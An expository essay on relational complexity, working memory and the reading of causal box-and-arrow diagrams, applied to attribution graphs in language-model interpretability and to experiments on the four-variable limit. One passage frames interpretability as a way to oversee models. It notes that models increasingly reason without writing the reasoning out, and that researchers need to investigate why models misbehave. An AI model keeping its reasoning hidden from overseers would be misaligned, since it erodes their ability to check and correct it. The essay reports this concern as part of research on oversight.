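# Relational complexity, working memory and the reading of multi-step diagram chains

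## Diagrams, hops and working memory

Biologists, engineers and economists often explain how something works with a diagram of boxes and arrows, in which A affects B, B affects C, and so on to some outcome. In recent years, researchers have begun to describe the inner workings of AI language models the same way. Relational complexity theory, from cognitive psychology, partly explains how much of such a chain a reader can hold in mind as one explanation rather than as a list of separate arrows. It measures the difficulty of a reasoning step by the number of variables a person must consider together, and puts the adult limit at about four. This limit applies to the variables in a single step, not the arrows in a chain, and much of the confusion about readable diagrams comes from treating the two as the same.

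### Following a path and explaining it

A node-link diagram uses points or boxes (nodes) to represent things and lines or arrows (links) to represent relations between them. Family trees and railway maps are examples. A hop is a step along one link from one node to the next. A chain is a sequence of hops in which each hop starts at the node where the previous one ended.

Tracing means finding which nodes a path passes through. *VTDP*, a design guide from the University of New Hampshire's visualization laboratory, breaks the task into steps. The reader first finds the start and the end in the drawing and keeps a rough mental map of where they are. The reader then looks at the start, picks out the lines that leave it in roughly the right direction, and marks the node at the end of the best candidate. That node becomes the new start, and the reader repeats the process until they reach the end.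 A typical use is working out, from a drawing of who talks to whom, how a piece of news could have travelled between two people. According to the guide, the reader needs to remember only a hint of the path, because it is easy to find again by looking.

Integration, by contrast, means combining the links of a path into one account of how its start affects its end. For example, a diagram of a pond might have five boxes in a row: fertiliser, algae, oxygen, fish and mosquito larvae. Each arrow between them has a sign. A plus means that more of the first thing leads to more of the second, and a minus means that it leads to less. Fertiliser feeds algae (plus). Algae use up oxygen when they die and rot (minus). Fish need oxygen (plus), and they eat mosquito larvae (minus).

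A reader can find which boxes lie between the fertiliser and the larvae by tracing the arrows with a finger. To tell whether extra fertiliser means more larvae or fewer, the reader also has to work out that more fertiliser means more algae, hence less oxygen, hence fewer fish, hence more larvae. Someone who drops one minus sign gets the opposite answer, even after visiting every box in the right order. The conclusions reached partway, such as "more fertiliser, less oxygen", are intermediate results. The reader needs them for later steps, but no box or arrow shows them or the net effect of fertiliser on larvae.

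A reader who has integrated the chain can also predict what happens when one of its links changes. Suppose the owner of the pond installs a pump that keeps the oxygen level steady. This breaks the chain in the middle, so fertiliser no longer affects the larvae, at least by this route. A reader who has only memorised "more fertiliser, more larvae", which is true of the original pond, cannot predict the pump's effect from that alone.

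Most advice on drawing these diagrams concerns the first job, tracing the links. UNH VisLab recommends short paths, few crossings between links, and no link that crosses an unrelated node. It also suggests that a clear static drawing may be possible for networks of fewer than 30 nodes and 45 links, and that larger ones need interactive methods. This advice is sensible, but a reader can still draw the wrong conclusion about the larvae from the pond diagram, which already follows it with five nodes, four links and no crossings.

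### Storing a result and using it

A reader following the pond diagram has to hold the intermediate results in working memory, the small store in which a person keeps information active while using it. Cowan, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *The Relation Between Attention and Memory*, define it similarly, as the set of mental components that keep a limited amount of information temporarily more available for ongoing processing.

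Not all researchers define working memory that way. The Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM? e pluribus unum* describes an earlier review in which the psychologist Nelson Cowan identified nine definitions across several disciplines. Some researchers use "working memory" only for the part of temporary memory that depends on attention and call the rest short-term memory. Others define it by tasks that combine storage with processing. Cowan and colleagues don't distinguish working memory from short-term storage. Interpreting any figure for "the capacity of working memory" therefore requires checking what its author was counting.

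Cowan and colleagues favour a model with two limits. First, recently activated memories fade, generally in less than a minute if the person took them in poorly, and similar items interfere with one another. Second, the focus of attention, which is part of that activated memory, holds about three to five unassociated items, or chunks (a chunk is a group of elements treated as one unit). Interference seems relevant to causal chains, since "more algae", "less oxygen" and "fewer fish" have the same form and are easy to muddle, though this is an inference from the model and not a finding about diagrams.

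The figure of "three to five items" measures how much a person can hold in working memory, so it doesn't follow that a reader can manage three to five boxes. In *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips argue that what a person does with those items needs a separate measure.

Their example is adding 79 and 86 in the head. Most people first add 9 and 6 to get 15, keep the 5 and carry the 1. Then they add the tens. During that second step they need to remember the 5 for the final answer, but it doesn't affect the sum of 7, 8 and the carried 1. Those three numbers together determine the result, 16, and changing any of them would change it. Placing the 5 after the 16 gives 165.

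Halford and colleagues accept that "working memory" can cover both storing the carried 1 in a sum and doing the addition. But they distinguish information stored for later from information that constrains a decision now, and count only the second as processing. The same item can pass from one state to the other, as the carried 1 does when the person adds the tens.

Halford and colleagues rely on earlier experiments, by Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch among others, in which holding some items in mind did not necessarily interfere with a task done at the same time. If storage and processing shared one set of slots, each stored item should leave less room for processing. Baddeley proposed separate systems instead: one store for visual images, another for lists of words or digits, and a "central executive" that does the processing. Cowan's model divides storage and processing less sharply, and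 it fits with theories in which attention underlies people's differences in both. Halford and colleagues write only that the two functions are "partly distinct". That is enough here, because even if the functions draw on some common resource, it is still possible to count separately how many things a person is keeping in mind and how many of them bear on the current step.

In the pond diagram, a reader who has got as far as "less oxygen" holds that result in memory while looking for the next arrow. The reader then uses "less oxygen" and the plus sign on that arrow to decide that there will be fewer fish. Like the 5 in the sum, fertiliser and algae play no part in this step, though the reader may still be keeping them in mind because the question was about fertiliser.

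### Diagrams of what happens inside a language model

A language model produces text through a vast number of numerical operations that nobody designed one by one, so researchers who want to explain a particular output have to find meaningful parts among them. They most often use features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that they treat as single meaningful units. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, worked with 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Some features responded to specific words and others to broader things such as a sentiment or a plan, and the researchers labelled them by looking at passages of text on which they were active. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as the part of a model's computation that remains after a researcher discards whatever was irrelevant to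 the output of interest. An attribution graph is a node-link diagram of how features affect one another and the output on one prompt (the text that the model receives). Its nodes include features, and its links represent causal effects.

These graphs start out enormous. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, report that a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links even after they have pruned the unimportant ones. They therefore gather features that play a similar role into a supernode, a group drawn as one node, and the simplified diagrams in both papers consist largely of supernodes. (The "tracing" in "circuit tracing" is the researchers' work of computing the graph. A reader who later follows a path through the finished drawing is tracing in the sense defined above.)

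Researchers still disagree about which unit to use. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that single neurons, which many researchers had abandoned as too muddled to interpret, can serve as the unit. In the model they studied, most neurons had either one computational role or one that mattered far more than the rest. If they are right, the nodes will be neurons, but the reader will still face a diagram of labelled nodes and arrows.

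People want to read these diagrams mainly to oversee the models. A model's written reasoning partly shows how it reached an answer, but it may be showing less than it used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. He also describes a growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved and to explain the causes clearly to the public.

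In the same update, Anthropic's team moves away from its old priority of fully understanding a network by decomposing it into parts. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and six others, had announced a similar turn at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly useful problems. After both changes, an explanation of why a model did one particular thing still has to make sense to the person reading it.

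Arora and colleagues point out that after researchers have found and verified a circuit, they still have to establish what each node does and whether the steps amount to a procedure that a human would recognise. Their system uses language models to write the descriptions. Ameisen and colleagues write of managing "cognitive load", and they prefer graphs with shorter paths because a reader then has fewer links to interpret. They offer that preference as an intuition and did not test it on readers.

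### An invented diagram

The pond has one drawback as an example, which is that most people know something about ponds. A reader who loses track of the signs can fall back on a vague memory that fertiliser is bad for fish. Labels on a real attribution graph give the same sort of help. A diagram with letters in place of labels takes it away:

```
word ---> P ---> Q ----+----> R ---> output
                       |
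                       S  (blocks Q's effect on R)
```

A word in the prompt activates feature P. P activates Q, Q activates R, and R raises an output, for example the probability that the model's next word will be "yes". There are four hops from the word to the output. Another feature, S, sits below the chain, and its line ends on the arrow between Q and R instead of on a node. When S is active, it stops Q from activating R, even if Q is as strong as before. S doesn't affect P or Q, and the diagram doesn't show what activates S.

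Real models do contain features that suppress others. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for known answers inhibit the features that lead the model to decline a question. But an attribution graph would draw S differently. Its links run from node to node, and each feature's activity is the sum of its incoming links, up to a threshold. S would therefore have a negative link directly to R, which would count against all of R's inputs, not only Q. The result is the same in this small case because Q is R's only source.

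A second difference is easier to overlook. By default, Ameisen and colleagues' graphs show only the features that are active on the prompt. On a prompt where S is inactive, the graph would show the full chain from the word to the output, without S. On a prompt where S is active and completely blocks Q's effect, R would be inactive, so the graph would show neither R nor any sign of what S had done. The invented diagram thus combines information that a researcher would have to gather from at least two prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used that kind of comparison to find the suppressed features behind the model's refusals to answer.

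## How relational complexity counts the load of a reasoning step

In the invented diagram, Q and S both affect R, so a reader who looks at only one of them can't always tell whether R will be active. Relational complexity is the number of variables that depend on one another like this within a single step of reasoning. Halford and colleagues, who published the measure in 1998 in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, proposed that the load of a step rises with this number, regardless of the total amount of information in the task.

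### From one variable to four

"Larger than" is a relation between two things, and one way to define it exactly is to list the pairs for which it holds. If S1 and S2 are both sets of animals, S1 × S2 is the set of all ordered pairs with one animal from each, including (cat, mouse), (mouse, cat) and (whale, dolphin). "Larger than" is the subset that contains (cat, mouse) and (whale, dolphin) but not (mouse, cat). More generally, an n-ary relation is a subset of S1 × S2 × … × Sn, and each entry is an ordered combination of n things, one from each set.

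The n places in such a combination are the relation's arguments. Different things can fill each place, so each argument is one source of variation. The complexity of the relation is the number of its arguments. A unary relation has one argument. "Ripe", for instance, holds for some apples and not others.

Halford and colleagues illustrate the higher levels of relational complexity with the choice of a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money a person has, the relation is binary, a set of pairs that match amounts of money with restaurants. If the importance of the occasion also matters, and matters more when the person has plenty of money, the relation is ternary, a set of triples of money, importance and restaurant. Hunger could also affect the choice, since it might make the person extravagant unless they are really poor. Money, importance, hunger and restaurant then form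 a quaternary relation.

The later versions are harder because the factors modify one another. A diner who knows that tonight is an anniversary can't tell what difference that makes until she checks how much money she has. The same difficulty arises when two factors in an experiment interact, because the effect of one depends on the level of the other. An experiment with three interacting factors and one measured outcome corresponds to a quaternary relation.

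Proportion is also quaternary. In a/b = c/d, all four numbers can vary, and whether the equation holds depends on all of them. Any three fix the fourth, so if 4/8 = 12/d, then d must be 24. Proportion is notoriously hard for children to learn, and Halford and colleagues suggest that this complexity is the reason.

Anything that stays constant adds nothing to the count. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, the reply by Halford and colleagues to the commentaries, compares two sets of equations to solve for x. One set is x + 4 = 7, x + 3 = 7, x + 4 = 8 and x + 3 = 8. The other is x + 1 = 7, x + 1 = 8, x + 1 = 5 and x + 1 = 6. Every equation has five symbols, so a rival measure that counts symbols scores both sets the same. In the first set, the number added, the total and x all vary, which makes three variables. In the second,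 the number added is always 1, so a solver can subtract 1 from the total and only two variables remain. Halford and colleagues expect the second set to be easier, but they offer this as intuition and report no test of it.

The measure applies only when a person represents relations explicitly and reasons with them, as in drawing an inference or working out what a sentence means. Halford and colleagues exclude vision and other specialised systems, which handle large amounts of one kind of input without measurable effort of this sort. They also exclude responses that people or animals have learned purely by association. For someone reading a diagram, the measure would therefore cover working out what two arrows together imply, but probably not seeing which way an arrow points.

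### The most complex step

Most tasks take several steps, and the steps can differ in complexity. Under the theory, a task is as complex as its most complex step, when the person uses the least demanding strategy available to people. Halford and colleagues give the example of counting peas in a box. Each pea takes one step, and each step only raises the count by one. Counting a thousand peas is therefore no more complex than counting ten, although it is tedious and easy to get wrong.

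The condition about strategy matters even in the earlier sum, 79 + 86. Adding the 7, the 8 and the carried 1 all at once relates four variables, the three digits and their total. Most adults could instead add 7 and 8 to get 15, and then add the 1. Each of those steps relates only three variables, two numbers and their sum. Because people can use this easier method, the sum counts as ternary. Adding two twenty-digit numbers would also count as ternary, although there would be many more chances to forget a carried digit. A procedure that a computer could run but a person couldn't would not lower the count.

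The pond diagram works in much the same way. The step from "less oxygen" to "fewer fish" relates three variables: the direction of change so far, the sign on the arrow, and the resulting direction of change. The next arrow requires another step of the same kind. Extra arrows add steps and information to keep track of, but by this measure they don't make any single step more complex.

Some tasks are harder to split into smaller steps. One of Halford and colleagues' examples is the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept." It means that the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. English speakers generally have no strategy for reading such a sentence in parts. They have to assign three nouns to five roles (the subjects of three verbs and the objects of two), and they can't be sure of any role until they have understood the whole sentence. "The man saw the girl who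 met the boy who slept" gives the same information but lets the reader process one clause at a time.

John Sweller, who studies how people learn to solve problems, gives an example that is harder to classify. If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find this surprisingly difficult, but they have little trouble with the same puzzle written as an equation. If Sunday is 1, Friday is 6 and tomorrow is x, then x + 5 − 2 − 1 = 6, so x = 4, or Wednesday. Sweller's commentary treats the two versions as equal in relational complexity because they have the same logical structure, so relational complexity would not explain why one is harder.

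The authors reply that the mental work differs even though the structure may be the same. Anyone who has learned to handle equations already knows which steps to take, and none of those steps is more than ternary. Someone solving the word puzzle has to work out how to divide it up, which requires grasping how its parts fit together. Planning is therefore a step too, and it can be the most complex one. This seems right, but it makes the count harder to apply. An analyst has to know how people actually do a task to judge its complexity, because the task's wording and logic aren't enough to determine it.

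Halford and colleagues suggest that when a step is too complex, a person may fall back on a simpler version of the relation instead of failing outright. Similarly, a researcher might run an experiment with three interacting factors but analyse them only two at a time. Most of the conclusions would be correct, but the researcher would miss any effect that depends on all three factors together and could not detect this from the simpler analysis.

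### Testing whether variables really interact

A relation can have three arguments and still be no harder than a binary one. The effective complexity of a relation is the smallest number of variables to which it can be reduced without losing information. Halford and colleagues test whether a relation can be reduced by splitting it into smaller ones, rejoining them, and checking whether the result matches the original.

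Their example concerns who played which game, and where. The first three rows below are the starting facts, and the fourth comes in later.

| Fact | Person | Game | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | John | tennis | school |
| 2 | John | soccer | park |
| 3 | Mark | soccer | park |
| 4 (added later) | Mark | soccer | school |

With only the first three facts, the relation splits into two lists of pairs, although it looks ternary because each fact has a person, a game and a place. One list shows who played what (John–tennis, John–soccer, Mark–soccer), and the other shows where each game took place (tennis–school, soccer–park).

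To rebuild the original, take each pair in the first list and attach every place that the second list gives for that game. John–tennis joins with tennis–school, which restores fact 1. John–soccer joins with soccer–park, which restores fact 2, and Mark–soccer does the same for fact 3. The rebuilt relation has nothing missing and nothing extra, so its effective complexity is binary. Anyone who knows the game knows the place, and it makes no difference who was playing. The three variables form a short chain with the game in the middle. (Splitting on the person instead would fail, because John's two games and two places could recombine to put him at the park playing tennis. One split that works is enough.)

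The fourth fact, that Mark also played soccer at the school, leaves the list of who played what unchanged but adds soccer–school to the list of places. Rejoining the two lists matches John–soccer with soccer–school as well as soccer–park. The split has lost information, because the rebuilt relation now contains the triple John–soccer–school even though John never played soccer at the school.

No other split does better. Splitting on the person produces the same false triple, John playing soccer at the school, along with John playing tennis at the park. Splitting on the place also produces it, along with Mark playing tennis at the school. Keeping all three lists of pairs and accepting only triples that agree with every list doesn't help either, because John did play soccer, Mark did play soccer at the school, and John was at the school for tennis, so the false triple passes. One now has to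 know who was playing to say where soccer took place, so the effective complexity is ternary.

One possible way to avoid this is to give every event its own name. If "JTS" stands for John playing tennis at the school, the whole table turns into pairs, such as JTS–John, JTS–tennis and JTS–school. Halford and colleagues answer that someone has to consider the person, game and place together to assign the name, so the pairs become useful only after that person has processed the ternary relation.

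The test also needs something to vary. In his commentary, the psychologist Juan Pascual-Leone thought the authors were assigning a complexity of four to "John played cricket at the Oval on Sunday", which has a player, a game, a place and a day. The authors replied that a single fact like this is just a list, and its complexity is indeterminate. Even when a relation can be split on paper, the split reduces the load only for someone who can find and use it.

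### Why an extra variable might cost so much

The limit of four comes from experiments on people. To explain why there should be any limit, Halford and colleagues use neural-network models of memory, in which many simple units hold information as patterns of activity.

Such a network has to bind the parts of each fact together. Suppose it stores "John loves Mary" and "Tom loves Wendy". If it records only that John and Tom love someone and that Mary and Wendy are loved, it can't distinguish these facts from "John loves Wendy".

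In Halford and colleagues' model, "loves", "John" and "Mary" are each a vector, a list of numbers that gives the activity of a row of units. The network also has binding units, one for every way of picking one number from each vector. The activity of a binding unit is the product of the numbers picked. Three vectors of four numbers each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 binding units.

The letters change meaning here. Let k be the number of variables in the relation and n the length of each vector. The relation needs k vectors for its arguments and one more for its name, so the number of binding units is n^(k+1). With n = 4, this gives:

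| Relation | Variables (k) | Binding units, n^(k+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 2 | 4³ = 64 |
| Ternary | 3 | 4⁴ = 256 |
| Quaternary | 4 | 4⁵ = 1,024 |
| Quinary | 5 | 4⁶ = 4,096 |

Each extra variable multiplies the number of binding units by n, the length of each vector. Vectors of four numbers are unrealistically short, and longer ones make the growth much steeper. With n = 16, a quaternary relation requires 1,048,576 binding units, and a quinary one requires almost 17 million.

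Two separate binary relations have four arguments in total, the same as one quaternary relation. But with n = 4, the two binary relations need only 128 binding units, while the quaternary relation needs 1,024. The quaternary relation needs more because it links all six pairs among its four variables a, b, c and d. Two binary relations, one between a and b and the other between c and d, link only two of those pairs.

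Storing more facts, by contrast, requires no more units. The network can store "Tom loves Wendy" in the same 64 units as "John loves Mary" by adding the two patterns together. The main problem is the number of units, which grows rapidly with the number of variables the network has to bind at once. Time is less of a problem, because if all the units work in parallel, retrieving a missing part of a fact is estimated to take at most about k + 3 steps.

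This leads them to expect a soft limit, where performance worsens gradually rather than collapsing at a fixed point. In one simulation, Halford and colleagues removed 93.75 per cent of the binding units from a quaternary network with n = 16, leaving 65,536, as many as in an intact ternary network. The damaged network still reliably distinguished stored facts from false ones. *Computational models of relational processes in cognitive development* (Halford, Andrews and colleagues, 2012) gives the same formula with the letters swapped. It places the limit where growing errors reduce people's performance to the level of guessing, which happened with five variables in an earlier experiment.

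Another family of models, developed independently, binds roles to their fillers by timing. The units for "the one who loves" fire in step with the units for John, and the units for "the one who is loved" fire in step with those for Mary, at a slightly different moment. One cycle is estimated to fit about five separate moments, enough for the name of a relation and four arguments. Up to ten might fit if the model allows some interference between them.

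The agreement is suggestive, but n^(k+1) doesn't by itself set the limit at four. It grows by the same factor from three variables to four as from four to five, and the point at which it becomes impractical depends on the length of the vectors and the number of units available. Tony Plate, a computer scientist, objects in a commentary on Halford and colleagues' article that the model would need an absurd number of units for realistic vectors. With vectors of 10,000 numbers, even a ternary relation would need 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, binding units. He defends another scheme that compresses the bindings so that the vector stays the same length however many arguments it holds. Halford and colleagues doubt that this scheme can do everything that reasoning with relations requires. But Plate also thinks that a scheme like his could produce a similar soft limit, so the measure doesn't depend on their particular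 network.

### One relation among four variables

*Relational knowledge* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 2010) states that human capacity is limited to "one quaternary relation in parallel". This means a single relation with four variables, though it is easy to misread as four relations at once.

"Four relations" doesn't specify a definite amount of complexity, because relations can share variables. A mare may be a foal's mother, love it and feed it. Those three relations involve only two variables, the mare and the foal, and Halford and colleagues' network can add them together with little extra computation. Four binary relations that share no variables would have eight. Halford and colleagues also doubt that people can process even two relations at once while keeping them independent, because the person would have to coordinate them, and coordinating them properly would turn them into one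 larger relation.

The limit of four applies to the variables related in a single step, not to the number of facts. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers from 1 to 10 has a hundred entries, but the relation is still ternary because each entry consists of two numbers and their sum.

### Can the theory explain away any result?

When people succeed at a task that seems far too complex for them under the theory, its defenders can explain the result in two ways. People may have used segmentation, breaking the task into smaller steps and doing them one after another, or conceptual chunking, treating several related elements as one unit. Pascual-Leone (1998), in *To appraise developmental difficulty or mental demand, relational complexity is not enough*, argues that these explanations make the theory too hard to disprove. He had been measuring mental capacity with a related count since 1970,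 and he objects both to how relational complexity is counted and to how the count is used.

Pascual-Leone's main example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To plan the first move with four discs, the player has to work back from the largest disc, which can't move until the next largest is out of the way, and so on down to the smallest. Halford and colleagues' table gives this first move a complexity of eight, but Pascual-Leone thinks they left out a goal and should have written ten. Either figure is at least twice the supposed limit, yet people solve the puzzle. Halford and colleagues say that chunking and segmentation reduce the complexity. Because the theory has no explicit rules for when these can occur, Pascual-Leone calls them "theoretical loopholes"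 for explaining away anomalies.

He also disputes the count of four units for proportion. He argues that understanding a/b = c/d requires grasping six: the four numbers, the idea of proportion and at least one of the two ratios.

In their reply, Halford and colleagues reject the charge that there are no rules. When sources of information interact, a person has to consider them jointly, and the test for effective complexity shows whether they interact. So an analyst can't claim that people segmented the task if the relation can't be split without loss. Halford and colleagues add that any analysis should start from an independently checked model of how people do the task. The analyst then counts the variables in the most complex step, and the experimenter varies that number while holding other things constant.

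The relational complexity of a proportion problem depends on how a person solves it. To check whether 4/8 = 12/24, a person can work out that 4/8 is 0.5, then that 12/24 is 0.5, and compare the two. This replaces the quaternary relation with ternary steps. But to come up with the method, or to see why it is valid, the person has to represent how all four numbers relate. The ratios count toward the complexity only if the person processes them.

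This answers the loophole objection where the test clearly applies, as it does to John and Mark. It is less convincing for proportion, where the same problem counts as ternary for someone following a known method and as quaternary for someone working out the method. The test alone can't establish which the person is doing, so without separate evidence an analyst could still choose whichever count fits the result.

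Pascual-Leone also has an empirical objection. Halford and colleagues put the age at which children can first handle quaternary relations at about eleven. If four variables is the adult limit, he reasons, performance on suitably graded tasks should level off at that age, but in his studies it kept improving. Halford and colleagues respond that eleven is only a median and the limit is soft. They also argue that capacity only makes a task possible, and children still have to learn the knowledge and strategies for it. All of this may be true, but the argument about learning comes closest to what he was complaining about, because if later learning can always explain later improvement, improvement after eleven can't count against the limit.

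The theory's predictions are the better evidence that it could be proved wrong. Halford and colleagues report that they predicted effects of complexity on children's understanding of balance scales, on hypothesis testing and on reasoning about other people's minds before anyone had observed those effects. Researchers later formalised the counting criteria in the Method for Analysis of Relational Complexity, which Halford and colleagues cite in their 2010 review as providing objective assessment. Even with this method, researchers can count the complexity of a causal diagram fairly only if they settle how readers work through it before looking at the readers' mistakes.

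## Experiments on the limit of about four variables

Two lines of research led to the figure of four. Memory researchers had been lowering their estimates of how many separate items a person can hold in memory, and Halford's group was testing people on problems in which several variables interact. The group's tests are more relevant to reading diagrams, because remembering four things is a different task from working out how four things affect one another.

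### From seven items to four

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested that people can deal with about seven chunks at once. The amount of information in each chunk hardly seemed to matter. For example, a word takes up one chunk whether it conveys one bit of information or five. If the word can only be "cat" or "dog", hearing "cat" conveys one bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If it can be any of 32 equally likely words, hearing "cat" conveys five bits, because log₂ 32 = 5.

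Halford and colleagues recount that later estimates were lower. In 1975 Donald Broadbent timed people as they recalled items from general knowledge, and found that the items tended to come in groups of about three. He suggested that Miller's seven might be the combined output of two systems, each holding three or four items. In 1984 Fisher found that people scanning a display most often processed four items at once, with a range of three to five.

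Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, also argued for about four chunks. He relied on conditions in which people could not easily group the items or repeat them silently, since both make capacity look larger than it is. In a later experiment, Cowan's group taught people some words in pairs and then had them say "the" over and over while they memorised a list. Participants remembered only about three units, whether these were single words or learned pairs.

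Some researchers still defend a limit of seven units. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) compared Cowan's four-unit model with a seven-unit model by Pascual-Leone. They considered whether the difference comes from how long people see the material, or from whether the count includes attention to the mental procedure as well as to the items. In one set of experiments, capacity estimates were about the same whether they showed compound visual stimuli for a long or a short time. The second explanation fits Pascual-Leone's analysis of proportion, in which he counted the idea of proportion along with the four numbers. If he and Cowan count different things, the two limits may be compatible.

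In *Chunking, Attraction, Repulsion, and Ensemble Effects Are Ubiquitous in Visual Working Memory*, Chunharas and Brady criticise models that treat memory as a set of separately stored objects. People group objects, and their memory of one object can shift towards or away from another.

A chunk and a value on a variable are both independent units that can carry any amount of information. Halford and colleagues therefore reasoned by analogy that if people can process about four chunks at once, they should be able to process about four variables. They illustrated this with the sentence about John playing cricket at the Oval, which they later called just a list. Someone can recall four words without relating them to one another, so recall experiments can't establish how many variables a person can relate. Establishing that requires a task in which people have to use the variables together.

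### Interactions among several factors

Halford's group tested the limit with statistical interactions, because interacting factors make no sense when considered one at a time. They first asked academic staff and graduate students who were used to interpreting interactions for the most complex one they could interpret "unambiguously and with confidence". Ten named a two-way interaction, 14 a three-way and six a four-way.

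The most common answer was three-way interactions, which Halford and colleagues took as a sign that people can process four variables, counting the three factors and the measured outcome. They attributed the spread of answers to the imprecision of the test. That may be right, but a third of these experienced people gave two-way interactions as their limit, and some of the spread could reflect real differences between them. The survey also recorded only what people believed they could do.

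Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested performance directly by giving people bar graphs of fictitious data on everyday topics such as cakes. The table below is an invented example, with average ratings out of ten.

| Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chocolate | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Plain carrot | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Iced chocolate | 7 | 4 | 3 |
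| Iced carrot | 7 | 3 | 4 |

People prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones in every row, but by different amounts. The preference is 3 points stronger for carrot than for chocolate among plain cakes, but only 1 point stronger among iced cakes. This is a three-way interaction, because the effect of flavour on the preference for fresh cake depends on whether the cake has icing. If these ratings came from adults, and icing made the difference between the flavours larger for children instead of smaller, then including the children would give a four-way interaction, with sixteen ratings to take into account.

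The participants were 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with this kind of data. Each problem paired a graph with an incomplete verbal description, and participants chose the wording that made the description match the graph. A description might begin with the preference for fresh over frozen cakes, then state whether that preference was stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate, and so on through the remaining factors.

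A four-way interaction normally involves more bars and words than a three-way one, so it could be harder just because there is more to read. To control for this, the researchers matched the problems as closely as they could. They compared one three-way interaction with two separate two-way interactions, which also take eight bars, and kept the amount of text similar. They compared one four-way interaction with two separate three-way interactions in the same way.

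Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. Participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions. According to *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a University of Queensland news release about the experiment, their confidence also dropped as the interactions became more complex. At the four-way level, participants made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

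The matching makes the drop from three-way to four-way fairly convincing. A five-way interaction of this kind fills 32 bars, so the size of the display may have contributed to the guessing at that level. The sample was also small and unusual. According to the news release, "most humans" cannot relate more than four variables. It seems reasonable to expect that people without training in statistics would do no better than academics, but the experiment didn't test them.

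The participants may not have had to consider all the factors at once. In the cake table, four subtractions give the preferences in the last column, two more give the differences between flavours, and a seventh gives the effect of icing on that difference. Each subtraction relates only three variables, two numbers and their difference. A four-way interaction takes 15 subtractions and a five-way takes 31, so a patient person with a pencil and printed numbers could get even the five-way interaction right without relating more than three variables at a time.

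Working in steps would have been awkward with the bars and sentences participants had to compare, and anyone who tried it mentally would have had to remember many intermediate results. The comment about everything falling apart could equally have come from someone who had forgotten one of those results or someone who couldn't see how the four factors fitted together. Halford and colleagues would presumably reply, as they did about proportion, that carrying out a known procedure is different from understanding the relation. But if some participants did work in steps, their errors partly reflect how well they could store intermediate results.

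### Four variables or five?

Halford and colleagues counted variables differently in their 1998 article and their 2005 experiment. In the article, they counted the measured outcome as well as the factors, so a four-way interaction would have five variables. In the experiment, they tied the limit of four variables to the four-way interaction, which Halford calls a "four-dimensional task" in the news release.

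The wording of the problems suggests how a four-way interaction can come to have four variables. The descriptions encouraged participants to treat the first comparison as a single thing, a preference. Let y(a, b, c, d) be the rating of a cake, where a is fresh or frozen, b is the flavour, c is the icing and d is the age group. This relates five variables, the four factors and the rating. The preference for fresh cake is

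p(b, c, d) = y(fresh, b, c, d) − y(frozen, b, c, d).

Someone who thinks in terms of p only has to relate flavour, icing, age group and preference. Preference combines the rating and the choice between fresh and frozen into one variable, which is an example of conceptual chunking. This reading also fits Halford's description of the four-way problem as "relations between relations between relations between pairs of bars", which takes the pair of bars as its starting unit.

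The same merging would lower the count for every other interaction too, including the three-way interaction, which was the commonest answer in the survey:

| Interaction | Bars | Variables, counting the outcome separately | Variables, counting the preference as one | Chosen as their limit in the survey | Result in the 2005 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way | 4 | 3 | 2 | 10 people | Used for comparison with three-way |
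| Three-way | 8 | 4 | 3 | 14 people | More accurate and faster than four-way |
| Four-way | 16 | 5 | 4 | 6 people | Less accurate and slower |
| Five-way | 32 | 6 | 5 | None | Chance |

Four variables is the last level before performance drops if the outcome counts separately. If the preference counts as one variable, people already struggle at four and guess at five. The survey and the experiment therefore support "about four" in different senses, and citing both for the same number overstates their agreement.

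It is safer to state the result in terms of interacting factors. Experienced people handle three interacting factors better than four, and they cannot handle five. In a causal diagram, the equivalent is several arrows that meet at one node and change one another's effects, as Q and S do at R in the invented diagram. Arrows whose effects add up are easier, because a reader can consider each one separately.

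### Relations that viewers miss

The participants in the 2005 experiment knew what to look for, because the incomplete description directed them to the comparisons. People reading a graph or diagram often have no such guide and can miss even very simple relations.

In *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, Boger and Franconeri (2024) showed people small bar graphs that each contained something improbable. One graph gave the heights of two children, Charlie and River, at ages 10 and 12. Charlie overtook River, which is unremarkable, but River also got shorter. In other graphs, a phone battery lasted longer on video calls than on audio calls, or a burger with fries had fewer calories than the burger alone.

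Each person saw one graph for 15 seconds and tried to remember at least two interesting comparisons or patterns. After the graph disappeared, they described what they had noticed, said whether anything hadn't made sense, and finally answered yes or no when asked if they had noticed the improbable relation. The researchers also asked about a second odd relation that wasn't in the graph, and excluded anyone who claimed to have seen it.

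Two versions of each graph showed the same data. One placed the bars for the improbable comparison close together, and the other placed them further apart. The percentages of people who missed the relation were:

| Graph | Number of bars | Relevant bars close together | Relevant bars further apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone batteries | 4 | 32% | 58% |
| Restaurant meals | 4 | 24% | 54% |
| Children's heights, three ages | 6 | 13% | 46% |
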